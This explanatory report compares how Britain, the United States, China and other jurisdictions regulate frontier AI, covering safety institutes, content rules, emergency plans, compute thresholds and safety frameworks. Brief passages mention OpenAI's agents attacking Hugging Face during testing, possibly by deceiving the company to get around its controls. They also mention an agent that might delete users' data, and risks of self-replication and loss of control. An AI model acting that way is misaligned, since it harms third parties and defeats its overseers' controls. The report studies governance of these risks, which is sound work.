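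In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on the most capable AI models, with £100 million in initial funding. It said it had based the taskforce on the one that bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, which was set up about three years earlier. In November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and focused it more on crime and national security.

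The institute tests whether models could help people hack computers or make chemical and biological weapons. Its researchers also try to get around developers' safeguards, and they publish some of their testing tools. It has no statutory powers, so it cannot demand access to a model or stop a release, but developers do cooperate. Anthropic said that it had tested the safeguards on Fable 5 for thousands of hours with the British institute, the American government and others.

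Britain's regulation of gene splicing also began with a new expert group and voluntary cooperation, but ministers made notification compulsory within about two years. The AI institute's access to models still depended on developers' consent three years after it opened.

The United States announced an AI safety institute within its existing standards agency in the same week that Britain announced one. The two countries regulate in different styles, so the fact that they adopted nearly the same new idea looks much more like the result of copying, or of a shared response to the hazard, than of national tradition.

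Labour promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and won that year's election. Two years later no frontier AI bill existed, and the UK Government's (2026) *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed none. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...*, called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

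A single AI regulator would depart from Britain's 2023 policy but not from British practice in general. Britain created a data protection registrar in 1984 and a Food Standards Agency in 2000. Since it has sometimes founded new regulators and sometimes relied on existing ones, its regulatory tradition can't explain why it chose to rely on existing ones for AI.

### Tradition, party, industry and China

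The University of Turku analysis of American policy discusses a long-standing preference for private innovation and limited government, along with technology lobbying, the division of power between Washington and the states, and competition with China. The preference for limited government is real, but a government following it would not threaten to commandeer a company's software or force it to cut off foreign customers. A lasting tradition also cannot explain why Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025 and signed his own plan for testing frontier models seventeen months later.

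Party politics explains the revocation well but explains less of what followed, because Trump's own policy changed without a change of party. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senators that Fiefia's AI safety bill was "unfixable", though Fiefia, like them, was a Republican. The bill died, but in June he unseated a Republican senator with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Britain, policy stayed much the same after Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024.

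Industry's influence is better documented. In May 2026 the White House had already invited executives to watch Trump sign the order on frontier models. It cancelled the ceremony after a night of pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, as Lennett reports. But Trump signed a very similar order within about two weeks. The companies also lost the Senate vote on the moratorium by 99 to 1, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law against their advice. Lobbying seems to have delayed and softened federal policy more than determined it.

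Trump said he withdrew the May draft because he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. He still argues that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). But Biden faced the same competitor and demanded safety reports anyway, so a rivalry that lasted throughout these years can't by itself explain why policy kept changing. The rivalry may have had more effect in Britain, though indirectly. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed their AI bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

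AI capabilities also changed. The administration moved toward testing after Mythos appeared in April 2026, which suggests that the nature of the hazard influenced its response. Even then, officials built the new framework from existing agencies and left participation voluntary.

Tradition is most visible in how the two countries handle disputes. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, the Justice Department sued Colorado, and private plaintiffs sued companies for cooperating too closely, all of which fits adversarial legalism. Britain's dispute over a single regulator took place mostly in policy papers and a parliamentary committee. But the British government had also given companies much less to sue over, since it had not ordered a developer to cut off its customers or passed an AI law.

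## China's AI rules and its emergency-response system, 2003–2026

Chinese regulators signed binding rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021 and on synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both sets of rules grew out of the government's long practice of controlling what people read and watch. China also has a separate system for managing emergencies, which it rebuilt after the SARS epidemic of 2003 and began to apply to AI in about 2025.

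### An app without an editor

Since taking power in 1949, the Communist Party has largely controlled which stories Chinese media feature. Newspapers and websites had editors whom the party could hold responsible. ByteDance's news app Toutiao, created in 2012, instead used an algorithm to pick stories for each reader. In December 2016, ByteDance's founder told a business magazine that the app didn't need an editor-in-chief. The party's main newspaper soon published a reply arguing that algorithms made editors-in-chief more necessary than ever.

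*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how this dispute shaped the law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, began with punishments. In April 2018 it ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. In 2019 it issued broad rules on the content that platforms should promote. The algorithm rules, in force since March 2022, require platforms to adjust their lists of popular topics by hand to fit "mainstream value orientations" and to let users switch off personalised recommendations.

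Regulation of synthetic media followed a similar path. In February 2019, a viral video replaced one actress's face with another's in an old television drama. That November, the CAC required labels on deceptive video, and its later rules extended to AI-generated text, images and sound. Those rules therefore already covered chatbots like ChatGPT, although the drafters hadn't expected such powerful ones.

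The CAC was created in 2014, after Toutiao, but the habit of content control it followed is much older. Because content control is also visible in newspapers and broadcasting, independently of AI, it is a better candidate for a real regulatory tradition than most that scholars have proposed for Europe or America.

### Who wrote the rules

Sheehan finds that party leaders set the general direction but did not dictate the details. The CAC knows a lot about controlling content and less about algorithms, so it may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation. One of its bureaus writes a draft and sends it to the other bureaus, then to other ministries. The ministries see the draft again after the public comments on it.

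Several outsiders changed the text along the way:

- The market regulator, which co-signed the algorithm rules, probably added their ban on using algorithms to compete unfairly.
- In September 2020 a magazine described how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders to run red lights. The rules now protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, and advisers on the draft told Sheehan that the article was the reason.
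- The technology company Tencent's research institute promoted the neutral term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes". Regulators adopted the term along with its broader meaning, so Tencent may have helped to bring more of its own products under the rules.

The protection of delivery riders has little to do with controlling speech, but the CAC's older job of monitoring and censoring online discussion may have influenced it. Sheehan thinks that job makes the agency unusually responsive to public anger. The authorities were less receptive to the riders themselves, and police often detained strike leaders.

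Most drafting happens in private, so Sheehan worked backwards from the finished rules through state media, technical reports and conversations with advisers. This method works well for finding where a phrase first appeared but is less reliable for explaining why officials chose it. Sheehan says it remains a mystery how "deep synthesis" entered the draft.

The rules' most important instrument was a registry of algorithms that could influence public opinion. China already required people to register building projects, books, websites and the colour of their cars. Such registration normally creates a record and doesn't require permission. An expert whom the CAC consulted mentioned New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, so the idea may have been partly foreign. China's registry, however, covers the algorithms of private companies.

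### A chatbot applies for release

Suppose that a company in Chengdu builds a chatbot to help schoolchildren with their homework. Because the company wants to offer it to the public, it must follow the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. The steps are roughly these:

1. The company documents where its training data came from, how people labelled the data, and how it will monitor the chatbot after release.
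2. It tests the chatbot against 31 risks in a national standard from April 2025. These concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.
3. It registers the chatbot and submits a security assessment.
4. Officials may check its answers themselves, especially on politically sensitive subjects.
5. After release, it must mark AI-generated content with a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, a duty that began in September 2025.

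Formally, the third step is only a registration. Sheehan reports that officials withhold acceptance until they think the model is safe enough, so the registry works much like a licence. This is a case of conversion, and it meant the CAC didn't need a new licensing law.

The number of generative AI services filed with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A draft standard from October 2023 required chatbots to give acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of sensitive prompts, which is fairly tolerant for a system built to control speech. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials worry less about a chatbot's mistake than about a viral post because only one user sees the mistake.

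None of the five steps would reveal whether the homework chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent. The required tests don't look for this ability, and the chatbot could have it even if its ordinary answers were impeccable. A rule about offering a service to the public also doesn't cover incidents during development, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

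### Emergency management after SARS

SARS appeared in southern China in late 2002, and local officials kept it quiet for months. On 20 April 2003 the authorities raised the number of confirmed cases in Beijing from 37 to 339, and the party removed the health minister and the city's mayor. The disease killed 349 people in mainland China.

The government then rebuilt its emergency system, which had mostly dealt with each kind of disaster separately. It told ministries and provinces to write emergency plans, and its Emergency Response Law took effect in November 2007. The law divides emergency management into four phases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for AI in each phase. Some of these measures appear below beside typical measures against an epidemic.

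| Phase | Epidemic | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevention and preparedness** | Stockpile masks and train hospital staff | Decide in advance which safeguards a dangerous capability would require |
| **Monitoring and early warning** | Look for unusual clusters of cases | Test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests |
| **Response and rescue** | Treat patients and trace their contacts | Cut off access to the model |
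| **Recovery and reconstruction** | Revise the plans after an inquiry | Investigate what failed and update the safeguards |

American emergency managers have used a scheme very similar to China's four phases since the late 1970s. Almost any safety measure fits into one of the four, so finding that AI measures do too is weak evidence that China's emergency tradition will shape its AI policy.

Early warning depends on people reporting bad news, and SARS had shown that this was a weak point in China. The government therefore built an online system for hospitals to report infectious diseases directly to national officials. But when Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, the warning still came late, and police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about the disease. China's control of speech had interfered with its emergency system, and the same could happen with AI if officials saw an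 engineer's warning about a model as a harmful rumour.

### AI in the emergency plan

In February 2025 a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area that needs mass monitoring and prevention. Two months later President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, which they define as events causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

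They may be right, but inclusion on a list doesn't show how much damage officials have in mind. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so "AI security" could refer to anything from a rogue model to a data leak.

The guidelines for generative AI that followed in September 2025 are more specific. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, organized them around the law's four phases. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories taken from an existing cybersecurity standard, and into four levels of severity: especially major, major, fairly major and ordinary. The Emergency Response Law had used the same four names for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics since 2007. The levels are clearly inherited from that law, although cybersecurity officials had already borrowed them before anyone applied them to AI.

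According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of 2025, a provider must alert the authorities immediately when an incident is at least fairly major and also either happens five times within 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users, or is likely to have a bad influence on society. Incidents of that severity include large data leaks and serious violations of "core socialist values".

If the homework chatbot seriously violated those values five times in a day, the company would have to report it at once. If it gave one user a workable recipe for a nerve agent, the incident would meet neither numerical test, and the company would have to decide whether the vaguer test of social influence applied. Counting users makes sense for offensive content, which does more damage as it spreads, but it is a poor measure of dangerous knowledge because one recipient may be enough to cause harm.

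Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) described the guidelines as content control. That label is a little narrow, because the guidelines also cover cyberattacks, but it fits the reporting rule. Officials who already worked on cybersecurity and online content brought AI into the emergency system, and they applied their own ideas of what counts as an emergency.

### What is missing for catastrophes

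Zhang and colleagues find that China already has many of the regulatory tools for dealing with catastrophic risks. Providers must register and test models before release, monitor them afterwards and report incidents. Regulators have also been willing to set numerical limits for a model's behaviour. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document first published in 2024, discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.

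The main gap is between that document and the binding requirements, which don't make developers test for dangerous capabilities before release or decide in advance what to do if they find one. A February 2024 draft of the release standard told providers to pay attention to models that could copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons, but the 31 risks in the final version don't cover tests for dangerous capabilities.

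Companies have promised to do some of this voluntarily. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024. But only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations, according to a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but kept the results private.

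They propose making registration depend on passing tests for dangerous capabilities and on having a frontier safety framework, the kind of plan that American developers began to publish in 2023. This would be fairly easy to administer, because companies already submit documents and test results before release. It would still leave out models that a company uses only internally, unless regulators also required tests during development. And because the registry already works through private negotiation, the public might learn little about whether a company had followed its plan.

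### Agents, companions and labels

Early in 2026, many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can operate a user's other software. China's cybersecurity emergency centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important data. Central regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. Cybersecurity officials recognised the danger as the familiar problem of software with too much access. Testing whether OpenClaw's answers were politically acceptable would not have revealed it.

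In October 2025, China amended its 2016 Cybersecurity Law to add a clause on AI. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026 and, according to the University of Turku analysis, brought AI into national law for the first time. The clause supports AI research and calls for ethical rules and better risk monitoring and assessment. Adding it to an existing law is a case of layering, and it left China without a comprehensive AI statute.

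In April 2026, ten government departments issued a guideline that requires companies and other bodies working on AI to set up ethics committees. It also links ethics reviews to the algorithm registry. Systems that could sway public opinion, affect people's emotions or make decisions in safety-critical settings need a further review by government-organised experts.

Rules for human-like AI, such as chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner, followed on 15 July 2026. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) describes the version that the CAC published for comment in December 2025. That draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, to step in when someone seemed addicted or severely distressed, and to get a guardian's consent before offering a child emotional companionship. A service would need a security assessment at launch and again when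 it reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. According to CoinGeek's *China moves to rein in 'anthropomorphic' AI chatbots*, the draft also required providers to file with the existing algorithm registry, with annual checks by the CAC.

The Chengdu company's homework chatbot would probably also come under these rules if it had a warm personality that children could confide in. The rules improve on content control by addressing unhealthy dependence, which can develop over a thousand messages that a filter would pass as harmless one by one. The instruments are mostly familiar, though. Even the rule about time had a precedent in China's limits on how long children may play online games, which have been in place since 2019.

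Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba removed their chatbots' user-made characters on the day the rules took effect, and that Tencent had done so in June. The 2025 edition of TC260's safety framework had already listed dependence on human-like AI above loss of control among its ethical risks, according to ChinaTalk's *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends*. The framework also warned that AI could challenge the social order, including people's views on having children. Officials worried about the birth rate may therefore have had their own reason to discourage artificial partners.

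Enforcement became stricter in 2026, particularly on labelling, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the CAC punished several apps, including ByteDance's video editor Jianying. Mills also reports that a third edition of the safety framework, published that September, extends to AI agents and open-source models. If so, official guidance is catching up with problems like OpenClaw, though such guidance has not been binding so far.

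Official statements still give content a prominent place. In September 2026 the CAC published an article on the risks of AI by an official named Chen. ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026) summarises his list of risks, which begins with false content and includes hacking, data leaks, the manipulation of public opinion and autonomous weapons. The summary doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of human control.

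### Growth and borrowed ideas

| Response | Body | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm rules, 2022** | Existing: CAC, with three other agencies | Familiar content rules and registration, with some new rights for users |
| **Generative AI rules, 2023** | Existing: CAC, with six other agencies | Familiar registration, now used like a licence, with new tests |
| **Voluntary commitments, 2024** | Existing industry alliance | New in China, and similar to an international pledge |
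| **Emergency guidelines, 2025** | Existing: cybersecurity standards committee | Familiar phases and levels of severity |
| **Human-like AI rules, 2026** | Existing: CAC | Familiar registration and assessment, with new duties on emotional dependence |

Most of the table supports both forms of the claim about tradition. The Carnegie Endowment explains the strictness of the rules differently. It argues that China's leaders loosen controls to help companies grow when they feel technologically behind, and tighten them again when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020 they spent heavily on AI and regulated it little. Then the economy recovered quickly from the first Covid-19 lockdown, Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and the government cracked down on technology companies.

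The mood reversed when ChatGPT made China appear to have fallen behind, just as economic growth dropped to 3.1 percent in 2022 and youth unemployment rose toward 21.3 percent. The CAC's first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, followed its usual approach and required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Chinese scholars proposed changes, Baidu and other companies lobbied, and the final version that July was noticeably softer. The state's economic planning agency signed it second, after the CAC, and the government put off its plans for a general AI law.

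China's regulatory tradition was the same in 2021 and 2023, so it can't explain why the rules became softer. Economic priorities seem to have determined how strict the rules were. But the CAC kept the registry throughout, which suggests that tradition determined which instrument officials used.

The Carnegie Endowment's theory is harder to test after early 2025, when DeepSeek's success restored China's confidence but the economy was still weak, because those two conditions led to opposite predictions. The government tightened the rules on labels and companions, but its National Data Administration also proposed in November 2026 to make more data available for AI, as Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026) reports. Different agencies may have pursued different goals.

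Foreign ideas also explain some of China's approach to AI. Nearly all the early articles on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. The December 2024 commitments closely resemble those that companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul that May. In February 2025 China launched an association that describes itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the launch a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI.

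In July 2025, a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a frontier safety framework. A model that crosses one of the framework's "yellow lines" needs more safeguards, and crossing a "red line" can stop its release. The framework's tests for biological risks, which include some developed in the United States, do not come from China's tradition of controlling speech.

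So far, almost all the instruments China has borrowed are voluntary, and the binding ones come from its own regulatory practice. Three Chinese companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote. Zhang and colleagues propose making a framework a condition of registration, which would use an old Chinese instrument to enforce an idea from American AI companies.

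## What is new in the rules for frontier AI, 2023–2026

China made most of its AI rules with agencies and instruments it already had. The best count of how common this is elsewhere comes from the August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues. The paper covers twenty jurisdictions that matter as markets and rule-makers, but none of them is home to a company that develops frontier models.

### Counting old and new bodies

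Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. A document counted if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with dangers particular to such AI. They also recorded searches that found nothing, to distinguish countries without a rule from countries they had not checked.

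The search found 101 instruments with 382 provisions. Only 85 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and 44 of those are from the EU and Brazil. The documents name 144 public bodies.

| Type of body | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Created for AI | 31 | 22% |
| Older, with a formal AI mandate added later | 84 | 58% |
| Older, with no formal AI mandate | 29 | 20% |

Only four of the 31 new bodies have enforcement powers, compared with more than half of the older ones, and one of the four exists only in a Kenyan bill. When governments created a new body for AI, it was usually an institute to study the technology, and they left enforcement to ministries and regulators that already had that power.

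These figures fit the weak form of the claim about tradition, but they have no baseline. If four in five bodies are old whenever a government takes up a new subject, the AI figure is not unusual. Bennett's study of data protection is not directly comparable, because it covered lead regulators, whereas Schwab and colleagues counted every ministry and supervisor that a document named. Three of Bennett's four countries created a new body to run the law, which would suggest that AI depends unusually heavily on old bodies if the two counts were comparable.

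The paper is also a draft, and it leaves out the United States, China and everything to do with defence. It covers a deliberately chosen set of jurisdictions, so its percentages don't describe the world as a whole. Its four subjects come partly from the AI Act, which helps to explain why the EU's coverage looks so complete. It counts each section of a document as one provision, so a long guidance note can outweigh a short statute.

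### Korea, Japan and a central bank

South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the sample, apart from the EU, that imposes binding duties on companies that build general-purpose models. Its Framework Act and supplementary decree, both in force since January 2026, require developers to assess and manage risks, but neither creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. The closest equivalent is a set of voluntary guidelines from the financial authorities, which ask banks to report any AI incident that could spread through the financial system. Banks file these reports through the system they already used for other failures.

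Japan chose a lighter law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025. It relies on guidance, requests for information and publicity, with no penalties for private companies, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). Schwab and colleagues count 25 relevant Japanese provisions, none of them binding. Yet a 2026 guideline requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to complete check sheets, and officials must verify a system before release and again after a major update. One expert told the researchers that Japanese companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

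That remark is better evidence of a national tradition than the guideline's text, because the same text might achieve little in a country where firms ignore advice. However, the remark comes from a single anonymous interview. Japan also isn't the only example. In 2026, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued a guidance note asking financial firms to have outside experts review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. The note is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence.

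The central bank could act quickly, without waiting for a legislature, because it already had a list of the firms, the power to license them and staff who dealt with them regularly. But it supervises banks, not the companies that build their chatbots, which are usually in another country and hold no licence it could revoke. A bank can do little more than ask for assurances in its contract with the developer. In the whole sample, 25 instruments cover a single sector such as finance or health. Only four of their 97 provisions concern testing the model itself, and regulators can't enforce any of those four.

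Sector rules also still use triggers that legislators wrote for other purposes. A bank, for example, must typically report suspicious transactions, data leaks and service failures, but those duties would not cover its chatbot explaining to a customer how to make a toxin.

### Thresholds, tests and frameworks

The case for novelty rests mostly on three instruments that few countries had used in this form before.

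**Compute thresholds.** A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, by the number of tokens, the small pieces of text it learns from, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take:

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

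In the EU, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, though its developer can argue otherwise. South Korea's extra duties apply only if a model reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations, is among the most advanced, and poses a severe enough risk. A model between the two thresholds would therefore face the EU's extra duties by default, but not South Korea's.

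Training computation appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But it measures only what goes into a model, and better methods can produce a more capable model with less computation. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, competed with the best American models of its day. It used about 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the EU's threshold. The EU partly allows for this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

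Thresholds like this have at least one precedent. During the Cold War, American export controls on computers used a limit on theoretical operations per second, which measured a machine's speed rather than the total computation that went into a product.

**Tests for dangerous capabilities.** A human uplift test measures how much a model adds to what people could already do. Researchers might give two groups of novices the same laboratory planning task, let one group use the model and the other only the internet, and compare the results, as in a medical trial. Laws rarely require such tests. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing and verification, but only two mention uplift tests. Only two binding provisions require developers to test their own models, one in the AI Act and one in the Korean Act. Most of the 136 also allow companies to assess themselves, and many name a type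 of test without defining a failing result.

**Frontier safety frameworks.** These began inside companies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A typical framework works like this:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.
2. It decides in advance which safeguards that capability would require, such as tighter security against theft of the model.
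3. It tests each new model for the capability, and repeats the tests as the model improves.
4. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must have the safeguards in place before releasing it, or sometimes before continuing to train it.

Anthropic said it had loosely modelled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels of American laboratories, which grew out of the containment levels that the National Institutes of Health set for gene splicing in 1976. The idea of matching containment to danger is therefore about fifty years old. The important difference is that each AI company writes its own scale and decides where its models belong on it, whereas NIH set one scale for every laboratory it funded.

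### Three legal versions

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish AI safety frameworks. Within two years, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and laws in California and New York included versions of this commitment.

| | EU Code of Practice, 2025 | California's SB 53, from 2026 | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers that sign and whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with a framework required if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Large developers, defined much as in California |
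| **What they must publish** | Summaries of the framework and of reports on each model, where this helps to assess or reduce risks | The framework, with trade secrets removed, and a report on each new model | A similar framework and similar reports |
| **How fast they must report incidents** | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
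| **Who receives the reports** | The AI Office | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the state's financial regulator |

Under the European code, the public may learn less than under the American laws, but the regulator learns more. The AI Office receives the full framework and model reports. Signatories must consider four specified risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation) and must normally use independent evaluators. A developer can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but still has to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk in some other way.

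California's frontier AI law lets large developers choose their own safety commitments, then makes it illegal to break them. Neither it nor New York's law sets a minimum standard of safety. A large developer in California must write a framework, publish it and follow it, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state used the same method in a 2003 law that required commercial websites to post a privacy policy and keep to it.

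The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody, so it would count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's code has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which seems to fit the attack better. But Schwab and colleagues point out that the code leaves near misses largely to the developer's judgement. The AI Office usually learns of a near miss only if the developer thinks it has undermined the case for the model's safety.

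### Convergence, copying or lobbying?

The clearest copying is between two American states, California and New York. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version that dropped the ban and was much closer to California's SB 53, which she said the law built on. California's legislators had themselves adopted the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations from Biden's 2023 order, using it in a 2024 bill, SB 1047, and keeping it in SB 53.

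The EU and California may both have drawn on the companies' own frameworks rather than on each other. Their rules resemble those frameworks at least as much as they resemble each other, and the EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. Both were also responding to the same few models and the same fears about weapons and hacking, so some agreement would be likely even without copying.

Lobbying probably best explains what the laws leave out. SB 1047 would have created a state Board of Frontier Models, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. After much of the industry opposed the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of researchers for advice. SB 53, which he signed a year later, had no such board. Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI asked California to treat companies that had signed the European code as compliant.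 Developers that already had frameworks lost little from a law requiring them, and they could hope it would take the place of a stricter one.

The two bills fit process sequencing, since the second avoided what had made the first fail. Weighing the causes more exactly would require a draft-by-draft history like the one Sheehan assembled for China.

Agreement will not necessarily spread further. Schwab and colleagues describe two views of the EU's influence. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and do the extra paperwork only for Europe, so the effects of European rules will stay in Europe. The other is that the code's safety measures change the model itself, and building a separate version for each market would cost too much, so companies will apply those measures everywhere. The second view is more convincing for safeguards than for published reports, which are most of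 what the American laws require.

Enforcement still differs a good deal. The European Commission can order a model off the market and fine its developer heavily. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither state lets ordinary people sue over a breach of the safety rules, which is surprising in a country known for adversarial legalism. South Korea's fines are smaller, at up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

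| Response | Body | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| **EU code, 2025** | Existing: the Commission, with its new AI Office | Familiar code of practice, with new frameworks and tests |
| **California, 2026** | Existing: emergency office and attorney general | Familiar disclosure and incident reports, with new content |
| **New York, 2027** | Existing: financial regulator, with a new office | Familiar disclosure and incident reports, with content mostly from California |
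| **South Korea, 2026** | Existing: science ministry | Familiar risk management, with a new compute threshold |

Existing institutions have had a particularly clear influence on who receives AI incident reports, as they did in data protection. California requires developers to report to the office that handles earthquakes and wildfires, New York to the officials who supervise banks and insurers, and the EU to the Commission.

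### Does AI need extraordinary measures?

So far, laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. Whether disclosure is enough depends partly on whether AI is like earlier technologies.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who call AI a "normal technology", argue against exceptional powers in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat an intervention as more extraordinary the more it has of three features:

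- It is precautionary.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse.
- It avoids the normal process of making law, for instance through an emergency order.

SB 53 has the first feature, little of the second and none of the third, because a legislature passed it and it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model. The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 had all three, at least if the flaw was as minor as the company said.

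Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection to such orders is practical. Limits on nuclear weapons work, to the extent they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They think AI has no equivalent and that rival or freely available models catch up with the best ones within months. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability scarce would have to control more and more, from the release of models to the publication of research.

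They would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, and hospitals and power grids could get help finding flaws in their software. Security researchers already use free tools that find flaws faster than any unaided person as a standard part of defence.

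This is a good argument against relying on scarcity alone, but precaution is less unusual than the paper implies. French boiler permits and the first rules for gene splicing were also precautionary. Resilience is also hard for a government to achieve. The paper admits that it requires many agencies to cooperate for years, which the American government does badly, and that this is one reason emergency powers look tempting.

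Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose preparing powers in advance without using most of them yet. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it might do so within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what form this will take or which rules would help.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
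4. Governments take years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and draft workable powers.

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* concludes that governments should avoid heavy regulation now but build the capacity for it. A web version of the paper lists measures including reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, testing before release and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Winter and Bullock consider the stakes high enough to justify spending money on a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless.

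South Korea's preparations after MERS support the fourth premise, while Canada's lapse after SARS shows that capacity can fade. The argument about cost is too broad, however. If a 5 percent chance of helping justifies almost any expense, a government can't use the argument to choose between two expensive projects.

A bigger problem is that governments eventually use the powers they hold, and use them for new purposes, as happened with the Defense Production Act. Winter and Bullock worry that early rules are hard to change, but a new agency with staff, a budget and allies in industry could be just as hard to change.

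The Internet Governance Project draws a nearly opposite conclusion from path dependence. It argues that early choices made in ignorance will bind people who know more later, so governments should respond to problems as they appear and look at most three or four years ahead. The group was criticizing a draft of the report that Newsom had commissioned, which called the weak security of the early internet a missed opportunity. It replied that nobody in 1975 could have known what to secure, because the internet protocol and the personal computer barely existed. That argument is persuasive, but the group also claimed in March 2025 that frontier models had not changed the danger from hacking, a claim that is much harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face.

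People who hold any of these positions can accept that governments should know more about frontier models, and disclosure laws like SB 53 give governments an easy way to learn more. They disagree mainly about whether a government can gather knowledge and powers without committing itself to using them.

### Choosing an analogy

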